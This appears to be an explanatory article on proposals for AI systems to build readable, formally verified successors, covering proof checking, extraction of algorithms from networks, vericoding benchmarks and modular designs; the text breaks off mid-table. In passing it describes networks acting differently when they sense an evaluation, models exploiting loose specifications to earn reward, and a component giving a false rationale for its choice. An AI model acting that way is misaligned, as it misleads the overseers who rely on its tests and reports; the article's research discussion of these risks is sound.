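# AI systems that build readable successors or rewrite themselves so that they can be verified

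## What it means for an AI to build a readable successor

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training process sets the weights through many small adjustments, and nobody can tell what the system will do by reading them. One proposal in AI safety research is that a capable AI should build its own replacement in a form that people can check. Such a replacement is a *legible successor*, and it could be ordinary program code with mathematical proofs, a set of modules that each have a known function, or a neural network with a more orderly design. The AI that designs or writes it is the *builder*, and the people, programs or weaker AIs that check it are the *verifier*.

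Supporters hope that people could rely on a readable successor without having to trust the AI that built it. Critics answer that people shouldn't trust a successor built by an AI they don't trust. Much of the dispute is about how much a verifier can check.

### Why a trained network is hard to check

A bank can learn how its ordinary software treats late payments by reading the lines of code that handle them, but a large neural network has no such lines. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network consists of billions of numbers, hardly any of which means anything to a reader by itself. Whatever the network has learned about late payments is spread across a great many of them, which also encode other things it has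 learned.

So people test the system, but they can try only a small share of the possible inputs. A loan form with thirty yes-or-no questions can be filled in 2³⁰ ways, a little over a billion, and a bank that ran a million of them through its network would have covered less than a tenth of one per cent. A language model accepts any text, so tests cover an even smaller share of its inputs. If a system passes its tests, people can reasonably guess that it will handle other cases well, as long as those cases resemble the tests. But a network that picks up on signs of an evaluation, such as an oddly artificial scenario, may act differently there than in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind would then add little evidence.

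The remaining option is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a network performs from its weights and activity. Researchers have had real successes on particular behaviours, but a safety claim usually has to be that the network contains no mechanism anywhere for doing a certain thing. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the problem of supporting such claims credibly as "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

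### Checking the product

The proposal avoids some of this difficulty by having the verifier examine the successor instead of the AI that built it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku against the rules without knowing who completed it, why they did it, or whether they are honest. If an AI could build a successor that can be checked in the same way, the verifier wouldn't need to consider the builder's motives.

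For software, the strongest known version of such a check is formal proof. A *specification* states what a system must or must not do, in a language exact enough for a machine to process. A *formal proof* is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule, that ends in the claim that the program meets its specification. A *proof checker* is a small program that confirms each step.

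Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A language of k symbols has kⁿ strings of length n, so the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, while a checker only has to read one string once. The checker for MetaMath, a system for writing mathematics formally, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives these figures and uses the same difference as the basis for a plan in which AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker.

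The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself check. It includes the checker, the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), and the chip. It also includes the specification, which has to mean what people think it means and is often the main concern. A short checker is valuable because a person can read that part of the trusted base in full.

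### Three routes to a legible successor

The most direct way for an AI to build a readable successor is to write down what it knows. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to a physicist, whose brain nobody can read but who can express the motion of a falling object as a formula that a computer can run. They argue that because humans are the only species that can do this at all well, a machine may need something like human-level general intelligence to do the same. Some researchers think that would be too late for a safety plan.

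On small problems, AI systems already write algorithms that people can read. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) argues for using AI to improve the performance of computer systems, for instance the scheduler that decides which job runs next or the load balancer that shares work among machines. The code that needs to change is often small, which makes the AI's version easier for people to interpret, and correctness is easy to test, for example by checking that the load balancer schedules every task. These are among the easiest cases, because one sentence can describe the wanted behaviour and a simulator can measure the gain with little compute. Nobody has such a short description of what a language model does when it drafts a contract or answers a medical question.

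In the second route, *extraction*, another AI gets full access to the trained network, works out the algorithm or knowledge in the weights, and writes it in a readable form. This route does not depend on the first AI's account of itself. As a practice problem, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest training a network on unsorted lists and their sorted versions, then asking the second AI to recover whatever sorting method the network has found.

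Extraction requires more accuracy than explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* that explanations of an opaque model must be wrong some of the time, because if they were always right you could throw the model away and use the explanations. Extraction aims to produce an explanation accurate enough to run in the network's place. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives reason for caution about this aim, since it shows that interpretable replacement networks can be fragile. Its ethics statement acknowledges that an adversary could exploit this fragility to produce a misleading interpretation, but also says the result helps practitioners certify when an interpretation deserves trust, so the problem may be manageable.

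A builder could also design a new kind of network that is easier to read, or a new training method that produces such networks. The successor would still learn from data, and the builder would not transfer its own knowledge to it. The successor would be *interpretable by construction*, meaning that a reader could understand its parts without someone having to explain them afterwards.

Human researchers have built readable models by hand. Rudin's group built a neural network for mammograms that has to reason by comparing parts of an image with parts of images from earlier cases. A doctor can look at both parts and disagree with the comparison. Rudin told Quanta Magazine that the constraint did not reduce accuracy on the standard computer-vision benchmarks, and that two of her students and a physician adapted the method to brain-wave recordings within a couple of months. She also said that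 such models are much harder to train, since the designer has to think about the reasoning process and get it right. This is one researcher's account of her own work, on tasks far narrower than general conversation, but it shows that a neural network can be readable.

The closest evidence on whether an AI could take over the designer's part is an experiment described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and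 for roughly $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. A search for readable networks would first need someone to write a rubric for readability, and a poor one would reward networks that merely look readable.

### Readable, proved and well aimed

People arguing about readable successors often confuse three properties: that humans can read the system, that someone has proved it meets a specification, and that its goals are acceptable. To see the difference, suppose a builder gives a bank the following list for scoring loan applications, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more.

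1. If the applicant has lived at the same address for ten years or more, the score is 80. Stop.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has held the same job for five years or more, the score is 60. Stop.
3. Otherwise, the score is 30. Stop.

Anybody can read it. It also provably meets the specification "every application gets exactly one score, between 0 and 100". Take any application. If rule 1 applies, the score is 80 and the process ends. If it does not, rule 2 either applies, which gives 60, or does not, in which case rule 3 applies, because rule 3 has no further condition. All three scores lie between 0 and 100, and no path leads to two of them. (The proof assumes that every application states how long the applicant has had the address and the job. That assumption belongs to the trusted base.)

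The list is bad because it gives higher scores to people who stay put, when the bank wants borrowers who repay. A nurse who has never missed a payment but moved to a new city and hospital last year scores 30, while someone who has defaulted twice but has lived in the same house for fifteen years scores 80.

A better specification helps up to a point. The bank could add "no one who has defaulted in the past two years scores 50 or more". The list now fails, and a verifier can show this with a single application from someone who has spent ten years at one address, defaulted last spring and scores 80. The builder puts a new rule at the top that gives recent defaulters a 10, and the list can again be proved to meet the specification, but the nurse still scores 30. The bank could keep adding clauses, but it wants people who score above 50 to repay, and a proof about the list alone cannot establish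 that they will. Proving that also requires a model of how borrowers behave, and the model's accuracy then becomes part of the trusted base.

A system can also have one of these properties without the others. A builder could deliver 200,000 lines of tangled code that nobody can read, with a valid proof that it always returns a score. A plain-English policy of a thousand rules might be readable line by line and still fail to cover some applicants because of a gap between two rules. A trained network might predict repayment better than either, but be unreadable and have no proof.

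The "goals" of a loan list are just what its score tracks, while the goals of an AI that plans and acts are the outcomes it steers towards. In such an AI the same mismatch becomes dangerous, because the system could satisfy every clause of its specification while working towards something its users didn't want but hadn't thought to forbid.

A reader who knows the subject can catch mistakes in what a model is doing that a proof would miss. Early in her career, Rudin worked with New York's power company to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. One of her models depended on the number of neutral cables. The company's people objected that neutral cables should not be in the model, and the problem was traced to a flaw in the database. No proof about the model would have found that flaw, because it was in the data. But the models were tiny, and the readers were experts on their own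 network.

### How much of AI development AI already does

The question matters now because AI companies report that AI systems do much of the work of making AI systems. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives the newest figure. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Anthropic had put the share of merged code at over 80% in May, and in the low single digits before February 2025. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that these numbers rest on internal records without independent verification, and that the prospectus never defines a "contribution". Claude does less of the research than of the coding. By Anthropic's own index, which Raj explains in *AI is now building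 AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

METR, an independent organisation that studies AI capabilities and risks, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the multiple ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other laboratories'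 models. This outside check is also incomplete, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The acceleration seems well supported, but its size is highly uncertain.

None of this amounts to building a readable successor. Claude's code may be readable (many Anthropic staff, though not all, think it is now about as good as human code), but a large part of its purpose is to train the next neural network, which is as opaque as the last. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has also said it does not foresee being able to let Claude safely design and build successive frontier models without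 meaningful human oversight or understanding. Building a readable successor is one idea for how people might keep understanding each new model.

A brief search of research preprints found no case of a person or an AI rebuilding a frontier system (one of the most capable models of its day) in legible form. A longer search might find one, and a company could have such a project without publishing it.

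## The case for turning learned knowledge into proved code

The most developed version of the proposal comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. They want people to use neural networks as research tools to find out how to do things, and then to replace the networks with ordinary software that does them. The software would come with a formal proof that it meets its specification.

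### Why the network might not have to run

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a neural network is needed for training but not for running what has been learned. Networks learn well because they are *differentiable*, which means that a slight change to any weight changes the error slightly, and a program can calculate in which direction and by how much. Training can therefore improve all the weights at once, in small steps. Python code isn't differentiable. If you change one character of a program, it will usually crash or do something unrelated, which gives you little idea which character to change next. A blind search would also have a huge number of candidates to cover. With 100 possible characters, there are 10⁴⁰ strings that are only 20 characters long.

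Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that neural networks owe their power to being differentiable, an advantage that no longer matters after training, and gain nothing from being unreadable. A trained network is one way of doing many calculations in parallel, and conventional software can also do that on the same chips. A readable program with the same algorithm, they argue, shouldn't be slower and might be faster. As evidence they cite work in which older methods beat networks at interpolation (estimating values between known data points) with few variables, a task very different from translation or conversation. The argument also assumes that the network contains an algorithm compact enough to write down, which critics dispute.

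### Four steps to a program with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps.

1. Discover the algorithm and the knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write a specification that the code must satisfy.
3. Write code that satisfies it.
4. Prove that the code satisfies it.

People traditionally did all four. Machine learning is now better at discovery for tasks such as translation, where neural networks outperform any program people know how to write. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping them notice missing requirements. Writing code together with a proof is so laborious that few projects attempt it. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has a full set of machine-checked proofs, but they took enormous human effort. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan,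 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, reports that published projects often need 3 to 10 lines of proof for each line of code. The plan depends on AI greatly reducing this effort.

The result would be *proof-carrying code*, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof, which the computer checks before running the program. Early uses covered modest properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another). Tegmark and Omohundro want chips and operating systems that run only code that comes with a proof, and that set stricter requirements for riskier programs. An operating system could record which proofs it had checked, so it would need to check each program only once.

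This works only if checking stays cheap as programs grow, which is why the 300-line MetaMath checker matters so much to the plan. Each line of a formal proof names a rule and the earlier lines that the rule applies to. The checker looks up those lines, applies the rule and compares the result with what the proof has at that point. It never has to guess, whereas anyone looking for the proof has to choose the right rule every time. (Other proof tools have larger checkers than MetaMath's, and bugs in them are a separate problem.)

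Finding a proof becomes much easier if someone identifies an intermediate result about halfway through it. With two possible rules for each line, a 40-line proof has 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion, but two searches for 20-line proofs have only 2²⁰ candidates each, or about two million in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at finding such intermediate results. Good programmers usually have an informal reason for believing that each part of their code works, and a model that can supply those reasons has already divided the proof into smaller parts.

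They go further and argue that proof is probably the only way to control a very capable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a capable enough AI may find it. This is right in principle, because any true property of a finite machine could be proved by checking its states one by one. But for a device with just 300 bits of memory, that means up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A safe system might therefore have no proof short enough to write down, so a failed search for a proof does not show that the system is unsafe.

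### Addition, worked through

Under the plan, a capable network can write down what it knows as code, or another AI can extract the algorithm from its weights. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) presented extraction as the fallback for when an AI isn't powerful enough to write the desired tool itself. He also predicted that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model would prove to store facts. The facts could then move to a database, and only the much smaller part that holds algorithms would need proofs. He mentioned that researchers had found a map of the world inside Meta's language model Llama 2. That suggests networks can store facts in an orderly way, but it doesn't establish what share of the parameters store them.

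His example of extraction was binary addition. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark co-wrote, gives the details. Binary addition works like school addition, except that the only digits are 0 and 1. You work from right to left, and at each position you add the two digits and anything carried over, write down one digit and carry the rest.

The researchers trained a recurrent network to add two binary numbers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a short list of numbers, the *hidden state*, as its memory between steps. At each step, this one received one digit from each number and learned to output the correct digit of the sum every time. When the researchers plotted about 10,000 of its hidden states, the points fell into four tight clusters, as two bits of memory would produce. One bit was the digit to output and the other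 was the carry, although nobody had programmed the network to carry.

Once someone has decoded the hidden state, everything the network does at each step fits into eight rows.

| First digit | Second digit | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
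| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The extracted program replaces the table with two rules. It writes 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two are. To add 6 and 3 (0110 and 0011), the program starts at the right with 0 and 1, so it writes 1 and carries nothing. The next digits are 1 and 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1. Then it adds 1, 0 and the carry, writes 0 and carries 1 again. Finally, it adds 0, 0 and the carry, and writes 1. The answer is 1001, which is 9.

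We can prove that these rules work for numbers of any length. In every row of the table, the three inputs add up to the digit written plus twice the carry out (in the last row, 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 + 2). Now suppose that the program has dealt with the k rightmost digits of two numbers, and that so far

(last k digits of the first number) + (last k digits of the second) = (the k digits written) + 2ᵏ × carry.

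Before the program starts, k is 0 and both sides are 0. The next two digits add 2ᵏ × (first digit + second digit) to the left side. On the right, they combine with the old carry to make 2ᵏ × (first digit + second digit + carry). According to the table, that equals 2ᵏ × (new digit written) + 2ᵏ⁺¹ × (new carry), so the equation also holds for k + 1 digits. The equation therefore holds for every length, and a program that writes the last carry as an extra digit at the front gives the exact sum.

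The published proof covers much less, only the addition of ten-digit binary numbers. The researchers translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it agrees with Dafny's own addition of such numbers. The program loops exactly ten times and drops the last carry, so 1023 + 1 comes out as 0. The paper describes the proof as covering any binary numbers, and Tegmark said in his talk that it covered "any numbers whatsoever". The general proof is short, as the argument above shows, but the published one covers only 2²⁰ pairs of numbers, about a million, and a laptop could establish the same result by testing them all in seconds.

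Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, objected instead that nobody can prove that a program adds correctly without first stating exactly what correct addition is. For addition, that statement is one line long, and Mayer expects that it is usually shorter to define a correct answer than to explain how to get one. But he thinks writing a specification becomes extremely difficult when it has to refer to things in the real world, such as people.

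### How the extraction method did on other problems

Michaud and colleagues automated every stage up to the Python program with a method called MIPS. It first looks for the smallest network that can do the task, since small networks are easier to decode. MIPS lists about 75 million possible network shapes in order of complexity. It jumps along the list until it finds a network that gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right, then works back to look for a simpler one.

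MIPS then simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, so it converts the hidden state to a standard form. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. These steps can make a large difference to the resulting code. The paper shows two programs for adding up the last five numbers in a list. One is full of constants such as 480 and 472, while the other just stores the five numbers and adds them.

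MIPS next works out what the clusters of hidden states stand for. If the network is storing whole numbers, the clusters lie on a regular grid. For example, clusters at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the network is storing bits, MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 labellings for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this step would need a better search to handle much more memory.

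With the labels in place, MIPS writes out the network's behaviour as a lookup table, searches for a short formula that reproduces the table, and puts the formula into a Python loop.

The researchers tried this on 62 tasks, including running totals, parity checks and simple physics simulations. They had dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, to measure extraction rather than learning. MIPS solved 32 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when given example inputs and outputs and three tries at each task. Both solved 19, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. The researchers caution that the benchmark cannot show MIPS to be better than language models, which can write many complicated programs outside the class of tasks the benchmark covers.

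The networks had also learned the tasks on which MIPS failed. For example, MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, even though each of those networks had a hidden state of only two numbers. The researchers identified two main causes of failure across the benchmark. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fit it. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network used continuous quantities, so there were no separate clusters to label.

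Some of MIPS's successful programs were hard to read. For a task where the output should be 1 if both input digits are 1, it produced a formula with six alternatives and two memory variables. The Python was correct, but a reader would struggle to see that it just meant "both". A successor made of millions of such lines would be code that nobody could usefully read.

This work is now mainly of historical interest. The largest hidden state on the benchmark held 81 numbers, and the paper left transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work. Since then, the language models that MIPS was compared with have improved greatly, and Tegmark has put more emphasis on having them write the code themselves.

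### Vericoding

In a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed that powerful networks learn new algorithms and then export them through *vericoding*. In vericoding, a person writes a specification, and an AI writes both a program and a formal proof that the program meets it.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, again including Tegmark, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications for testing this. They are written in Dafny, in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, or in Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the routine reasoning, while Lean requires more of the proof to be written out. The tasks come from earlier benchmarks, programming puzzles, the documentation of a numerical library, and the large-number arithmetic used in cryptography. Most require a single function, and a solution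 typically takes fewer than 100 lines. One task is binary addition for numbers of any length, with much the same specification as in the proof above.

The team removed any existing code and proofs and gave the tasks to nine language models with no special training. Each model had five attempts at a task (ten for large-number arithmetic) and received the error messages after each failed attempt. An attempt succeeded if the proof tool accepted it and a separate script found no cheating, such as a command that makes Lean skip a proof. The models could not change the specification.

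| Language | Tasks tried | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with Verus | 2,166 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

People usually quote the 82%, 44% and 27%, which count a task as solved if any of the models solved it. This is reasonable because a user can ask all nine models and keep whichever answer the proof checker accepts. The quality of the specifications is a bigger concern. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. So in nearly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the task was supposed to require.

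The results also depend on how hard the tasks are. *AlgoVeri*, another benchmark, uses the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, about half the usual headline figure.

Proving that *existing* code meets its specification is an easier task, and people sometimes confuse the two sets of results. The algorithm and program already exist, and the AI only supplies the hints that the verifier needs. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such programs, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% just over a year later, with Claude Opus 4.1. Bursuc and colleagues report a rise from 68% to 96%, but the 96% combines the results of several models. *AxDafny* (2026) lists 86.2% for DafnyPro, a specialised system also published in 2026, so this benchmark may have little left to measure.

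### Results since then

Vericoding has improved quickly. Verina, a set of 189 tasks in Lean, was part of the 2025 benchmark, and the nine models together solved 25.4% of it. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) solved 74% with Claude Opus 4.5, counting cases where the system proved that a specification was impossible to satisfy. An automatic solver handles the easy parts of a proof, and the language model works on the rest in Lean. Each task was given to 16 agents, with up to 32 turns each. In an earlier evaluation cited in the paper, the same model solved only 10% of Verina with 16 rounds of repair, so the setup around a model matters a great deal.

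*P³* (2026) got similar results by having the model plan the program and its proof together, which raised Gemini-3-Pro's score on Verina from 59.3% to 72.0%. This fits Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 suggestion that it is often better to create the code and the proof together than to write the code first.

Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, has claimed 96.8% on Verina. Gloeckle and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell how much of this score reflects real progress, because many Verina specifications already contain the solution. For example, the specification for counting the numbers in a list that fall below a threshold includes an expression that does the counting. A model can copy that expression into the program, which makes the proof trivial. Gloeckle and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring programs to use explicit loops and updates, and they used a language model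 to judge whether each solution complied.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (October 2026) reported that its system solved all 100 software-verification tasks in a Lean problem set. With Claude Opus 5, the count fell to 96 under a stricter rule that excluded proofs using certain axioms (statements Lean accepts without proof). The 27% came from different tasks, so the two numbers don't establish a trend, but they suggest that current models can complete many Lean proofs that the models of 2025 could not have.

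Progress on other kinds of code looks slower. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined 2,727 C functions that three language models had generated for the verifier VeriFast, and only 31.4% passed. The rate was 39.9% when the models received the most complete formal description of what the function should do, and 24.6% when they received only a description in ordinary language. Tan built a benchmark from a cryptography library that the Signal messaging app uses. Its proofs have to fit into a whole project, and Tan describes the first results as weak. Tegmark's group is working on a verified version of Signal itself, which would be a much more impressive demonstration than any of these benchmarks.

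Tan's thesis also shows that a rising score can mislead. He trained open-source models to write Dafny by rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted their work, and the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of this gain came from models exploiting loose specifications without solving the intended problem. After he removed the weak tasks, a new round of training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a verifier accepts a program and whether the program's specification captures what people wanted.

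### Does more intelligence make knowledge easier to export?

Vericoding benchmarks mostly cover algorithms that programmers already know. A model that writes a verified sorting program may have read hundreds of sorting programs in its training data. Replacing a network with code requires the network (or another AI) to write down the things the network has learned that nobody has ever written as code.

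Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export. In support, he points out that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest part of what they know into programs. If he is right, replacing AI systems with verified software would become more practical as the systems grew more capable.

This is very thin evidence. Cats and people differ in many ways besides intelligence, and language alone might explain the difference. People also have many skills they can't put into words, such as recognising a friend's face, and there is no obvious sign that the cleverest people are better at explaining how they do it. The conjecture is about the *share* of its skills that a system can export, and this could fall even if a smarter system, which knows more in total, exports more of them. If a network could export 10 of its 100 skills and its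 successor could export 50 of 1,000, people would get five times as much usable code, but the share would fall from 10% to 5%.

An experiment could test the conjecture directly. Researchers would take a series of models of increasing ability and choose tasks that the models do well but that no known program does well, such as judging whether a translation sounds natural. Each model would write a program for each task, with no neural network inside it. If N is the model's own score, P is the program's score and B is the score of a simple baseline, the exported share is

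E = (P − B) / (N − B).

If a model scores 90%, its program scores 70% and guessing scores 50%, the model has exported half of its advantage over guessing. The conjecture is that E rises from weaker models to stronger ones. If E fell instead, replacement would work worst for the most capable systems, which people most want to replace.

In this experiment, the researchers would have to test the programs on new examples and limit their length, because a model could otherwise fill a program with memorised answers. They would also need to check whether a stronger model was exporting more of its own knowledge or was just a better programmer. They could have the strongest model write programs that imitate the weaker models, using only examples of their answers. If those programs recovered as much of the weaker models' advantage as the strongest model's own program recovered of its advantage, better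 programming could explain the whole rise in E. If they recovered no more than the weaker models' own programs had, better programming would be an unlikely explanation. A program with a high score would still need to be proved correct, since E measures how well it performs, and somebody would first have to specify what a natural translation is.

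## The case for readable modules and explicit world models

Nobody can yet specify most of what people want from a capable AI, such as natural-sounding translation, so some researchers do not aim to prove everything about the successor. They would instead build it from parts that people can read and test. Others would leave the AI opaque and have a verifier check its proposed actions using a separate, readable model of the world.

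### Plain code, one reviewed change at a time

In 2024, two AI safety researchers in France proposed a method called *constructability*, in which a language model would correct a system's mistakes by editing ordinary code instead of adjusting weights. The model would submit each edit as a *pull request*, the usual way programmers propose changes to shared code. Other people can see exactly which lines would change, comment on them, and accept or refuse the edit.

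Suppose the system plays Go and loses a game. An existing Go engine finds the losing move. One language model explains why the move was bad, and another turns the explanation into a few lines of code. Automatic tests check that the new lines work and break nothing else, and then other models and people review them. If the system controls a robot, the code runs in a simulation first. People would deploy only the audited code. The language models that wrote it would stay in the laboratory, since nobody can guarantee that they are safe.

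The method uses heavy testing instead of formal proof. Its proposers think that proofs about real-world behaviour are often unreliable because they require an extremely accurate description of reality. Their example of heavy testing is SQLite, a widely used database program with about 590 lines of tests for every line of code.

Plain code makes some mistakes easy to see. In one case, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right because the coin had always been there. Testing it on more levels with the coin in the same place would not have revealed the problem. If the AI's strategy had been written as plain code, a reviewer could have seen that it moved the player right without checking where the coin was.

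The proposers cite two systems as early signs that this could work. Voyager plays Minecraft by having a language model write small functions for skills such as mining, and anyone can read those functions to see what it is able to do. Constructability would add a review of all the code before the agent runs, so that people could delete a skill such as fighting humans. Eureka uses a language model to write reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during training, and these outperformed the ones that human experts wrote. In both systems, though, the readable code is only one part. A language model decides what Voyager does next, and the robots in Eureka are still controlled by neural networks. (The wider case that plain code could perform well enough also draws on the record of chess engines and on an estimate that a person's lifetime of concepts might fit into 100 million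 lines.)

### A flower recogniser made of parts

The researchers also built a prototype that recognises one category of flower in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They started from an *ontology*, a diagram of which features make up which objects. For example, a flower head has petals around a central disk. They used an existing tool to cut each photograph into regions. One small network learned to recognise petals, another learned to recognise disks, and a third learned to recognise flower heads from petals and disks, with 85% accuracy.

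The full modular recogniser was right 76% of the time on a test set in which half the pictures showed the flower, so guessing would score 50%. An ordinary small network trained on the whole task at once was right 92% of the time, making a third as many mistakes.

This is a weak result, even for a first attempt. It covers only one category, and the system lost to a network that was tiny by current standards. The researchers also gave the size limit on their networks as 1,000 parameters in one place and 1,000 neurons in another. These are very different sizes, so it's unclear how fair the comparison was. The petal and disk detectors are neural networks, so a reader can follow how they fit together but not how either one works.

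The ontology may be a bigger problem. When the researchers asked Claude to extend an ontology to cover more pictures, it grew in proportion to the number of pictures. ImageNet has more than a million pictures, and nobody could read a diagram that size. The researchers suggest having Claude reorganise the ontology at regular intervals, but they haven't shown that this would keep it short without losing accuracy.

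Their safety argument also assumes, as a working hypothesis, that people can ignore "deep deception", roughly the risk that a very capable AI deceives its overseers in ways that their checks wouldn't reveal. They think this risk is probably overestimated, and the only defence they know of for a general superhuman system is formal proof inside giant simulations. They state this assumption openly, and many other plans share it. But it removes a large part of the problem that a legible successor is supposed to solve, because if the builder is honest, reviewers only have to catch its mistakes.

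### Open agency

Constructability aims to replace as much of the neural network as possible. Another approach keeps networks but limits what each one does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) credits the engineer Eric Drexler with an early version, the Open Agency Model, in which different parts of an AI system specify the task, solve it and check the solution.

A water company that wants an AI to run the pumps for a storage tank could train one network to read the sensors and control the pumps directly. In an open agency, people would instead write down the goal and the limits. One model would propose several pumping schedules, a second would predict the water level under each, and a third would look for problems. A person or a short program would then choose a schedule. The models would communicate in ordinary language or plain data, and the company would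 record every message.

AI safety researchers now also use "open agency" more broadly, for any agent that people assemble from opaque but safe components so that its planning is visible. Many current AI agents already work partly this way, since they write out their reasoning and pass subtasks between models. In a successful open agency, the goal would just be the text that describes it, so people could change the goal by editing a sentence, which nobody can do reliably with goals stored in a network's weights.

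The components could also be less capable than the whole system. A model that predicts water levels doesn't need to be able to write emails or move money, and it may never have an opportunity to do serious harm by itself. Such a model should be much easier to make safe than a general agent.

There are two main difficulties. The first is that a single network might do the job faster and better, because it doesn't have to write out its reasoning at every step, so companies would be tempted to use it instead. The second is that the components have to be safe, and a written record is useful only if it gives the real reasons for a decision. The model that proposes schedules could write "this one saves electricity" when it had chosen the schedule for some other reason.

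### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want an AI to come with a guarantee that someone can check, such as a proof that the chance of harm is below a stated limit, rather than just a good record. They call this family of designs *guaranteed safe AI*. Each design has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically what each action could lead to. The *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier*, here a program, shows that if the world model is right, the AI's behaviour meets the specification.

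The world model is necessary for the same reason the bank in the loan example needed a model of its borrowers. We can tell from the controller's code alone how much water it will request, but not whether the tank will overflow.

In this plan, the AI that proposes actions can be an unreadable network, because the verifier checks each proposal and only approved ones go ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable world model may be much easier to produce than a readable decision-maker; the rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays it well. They say that whether this holds in other areas is an empirical question.

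They grade each part on a scale, according to how much safety it would provide if people managed to build it.

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
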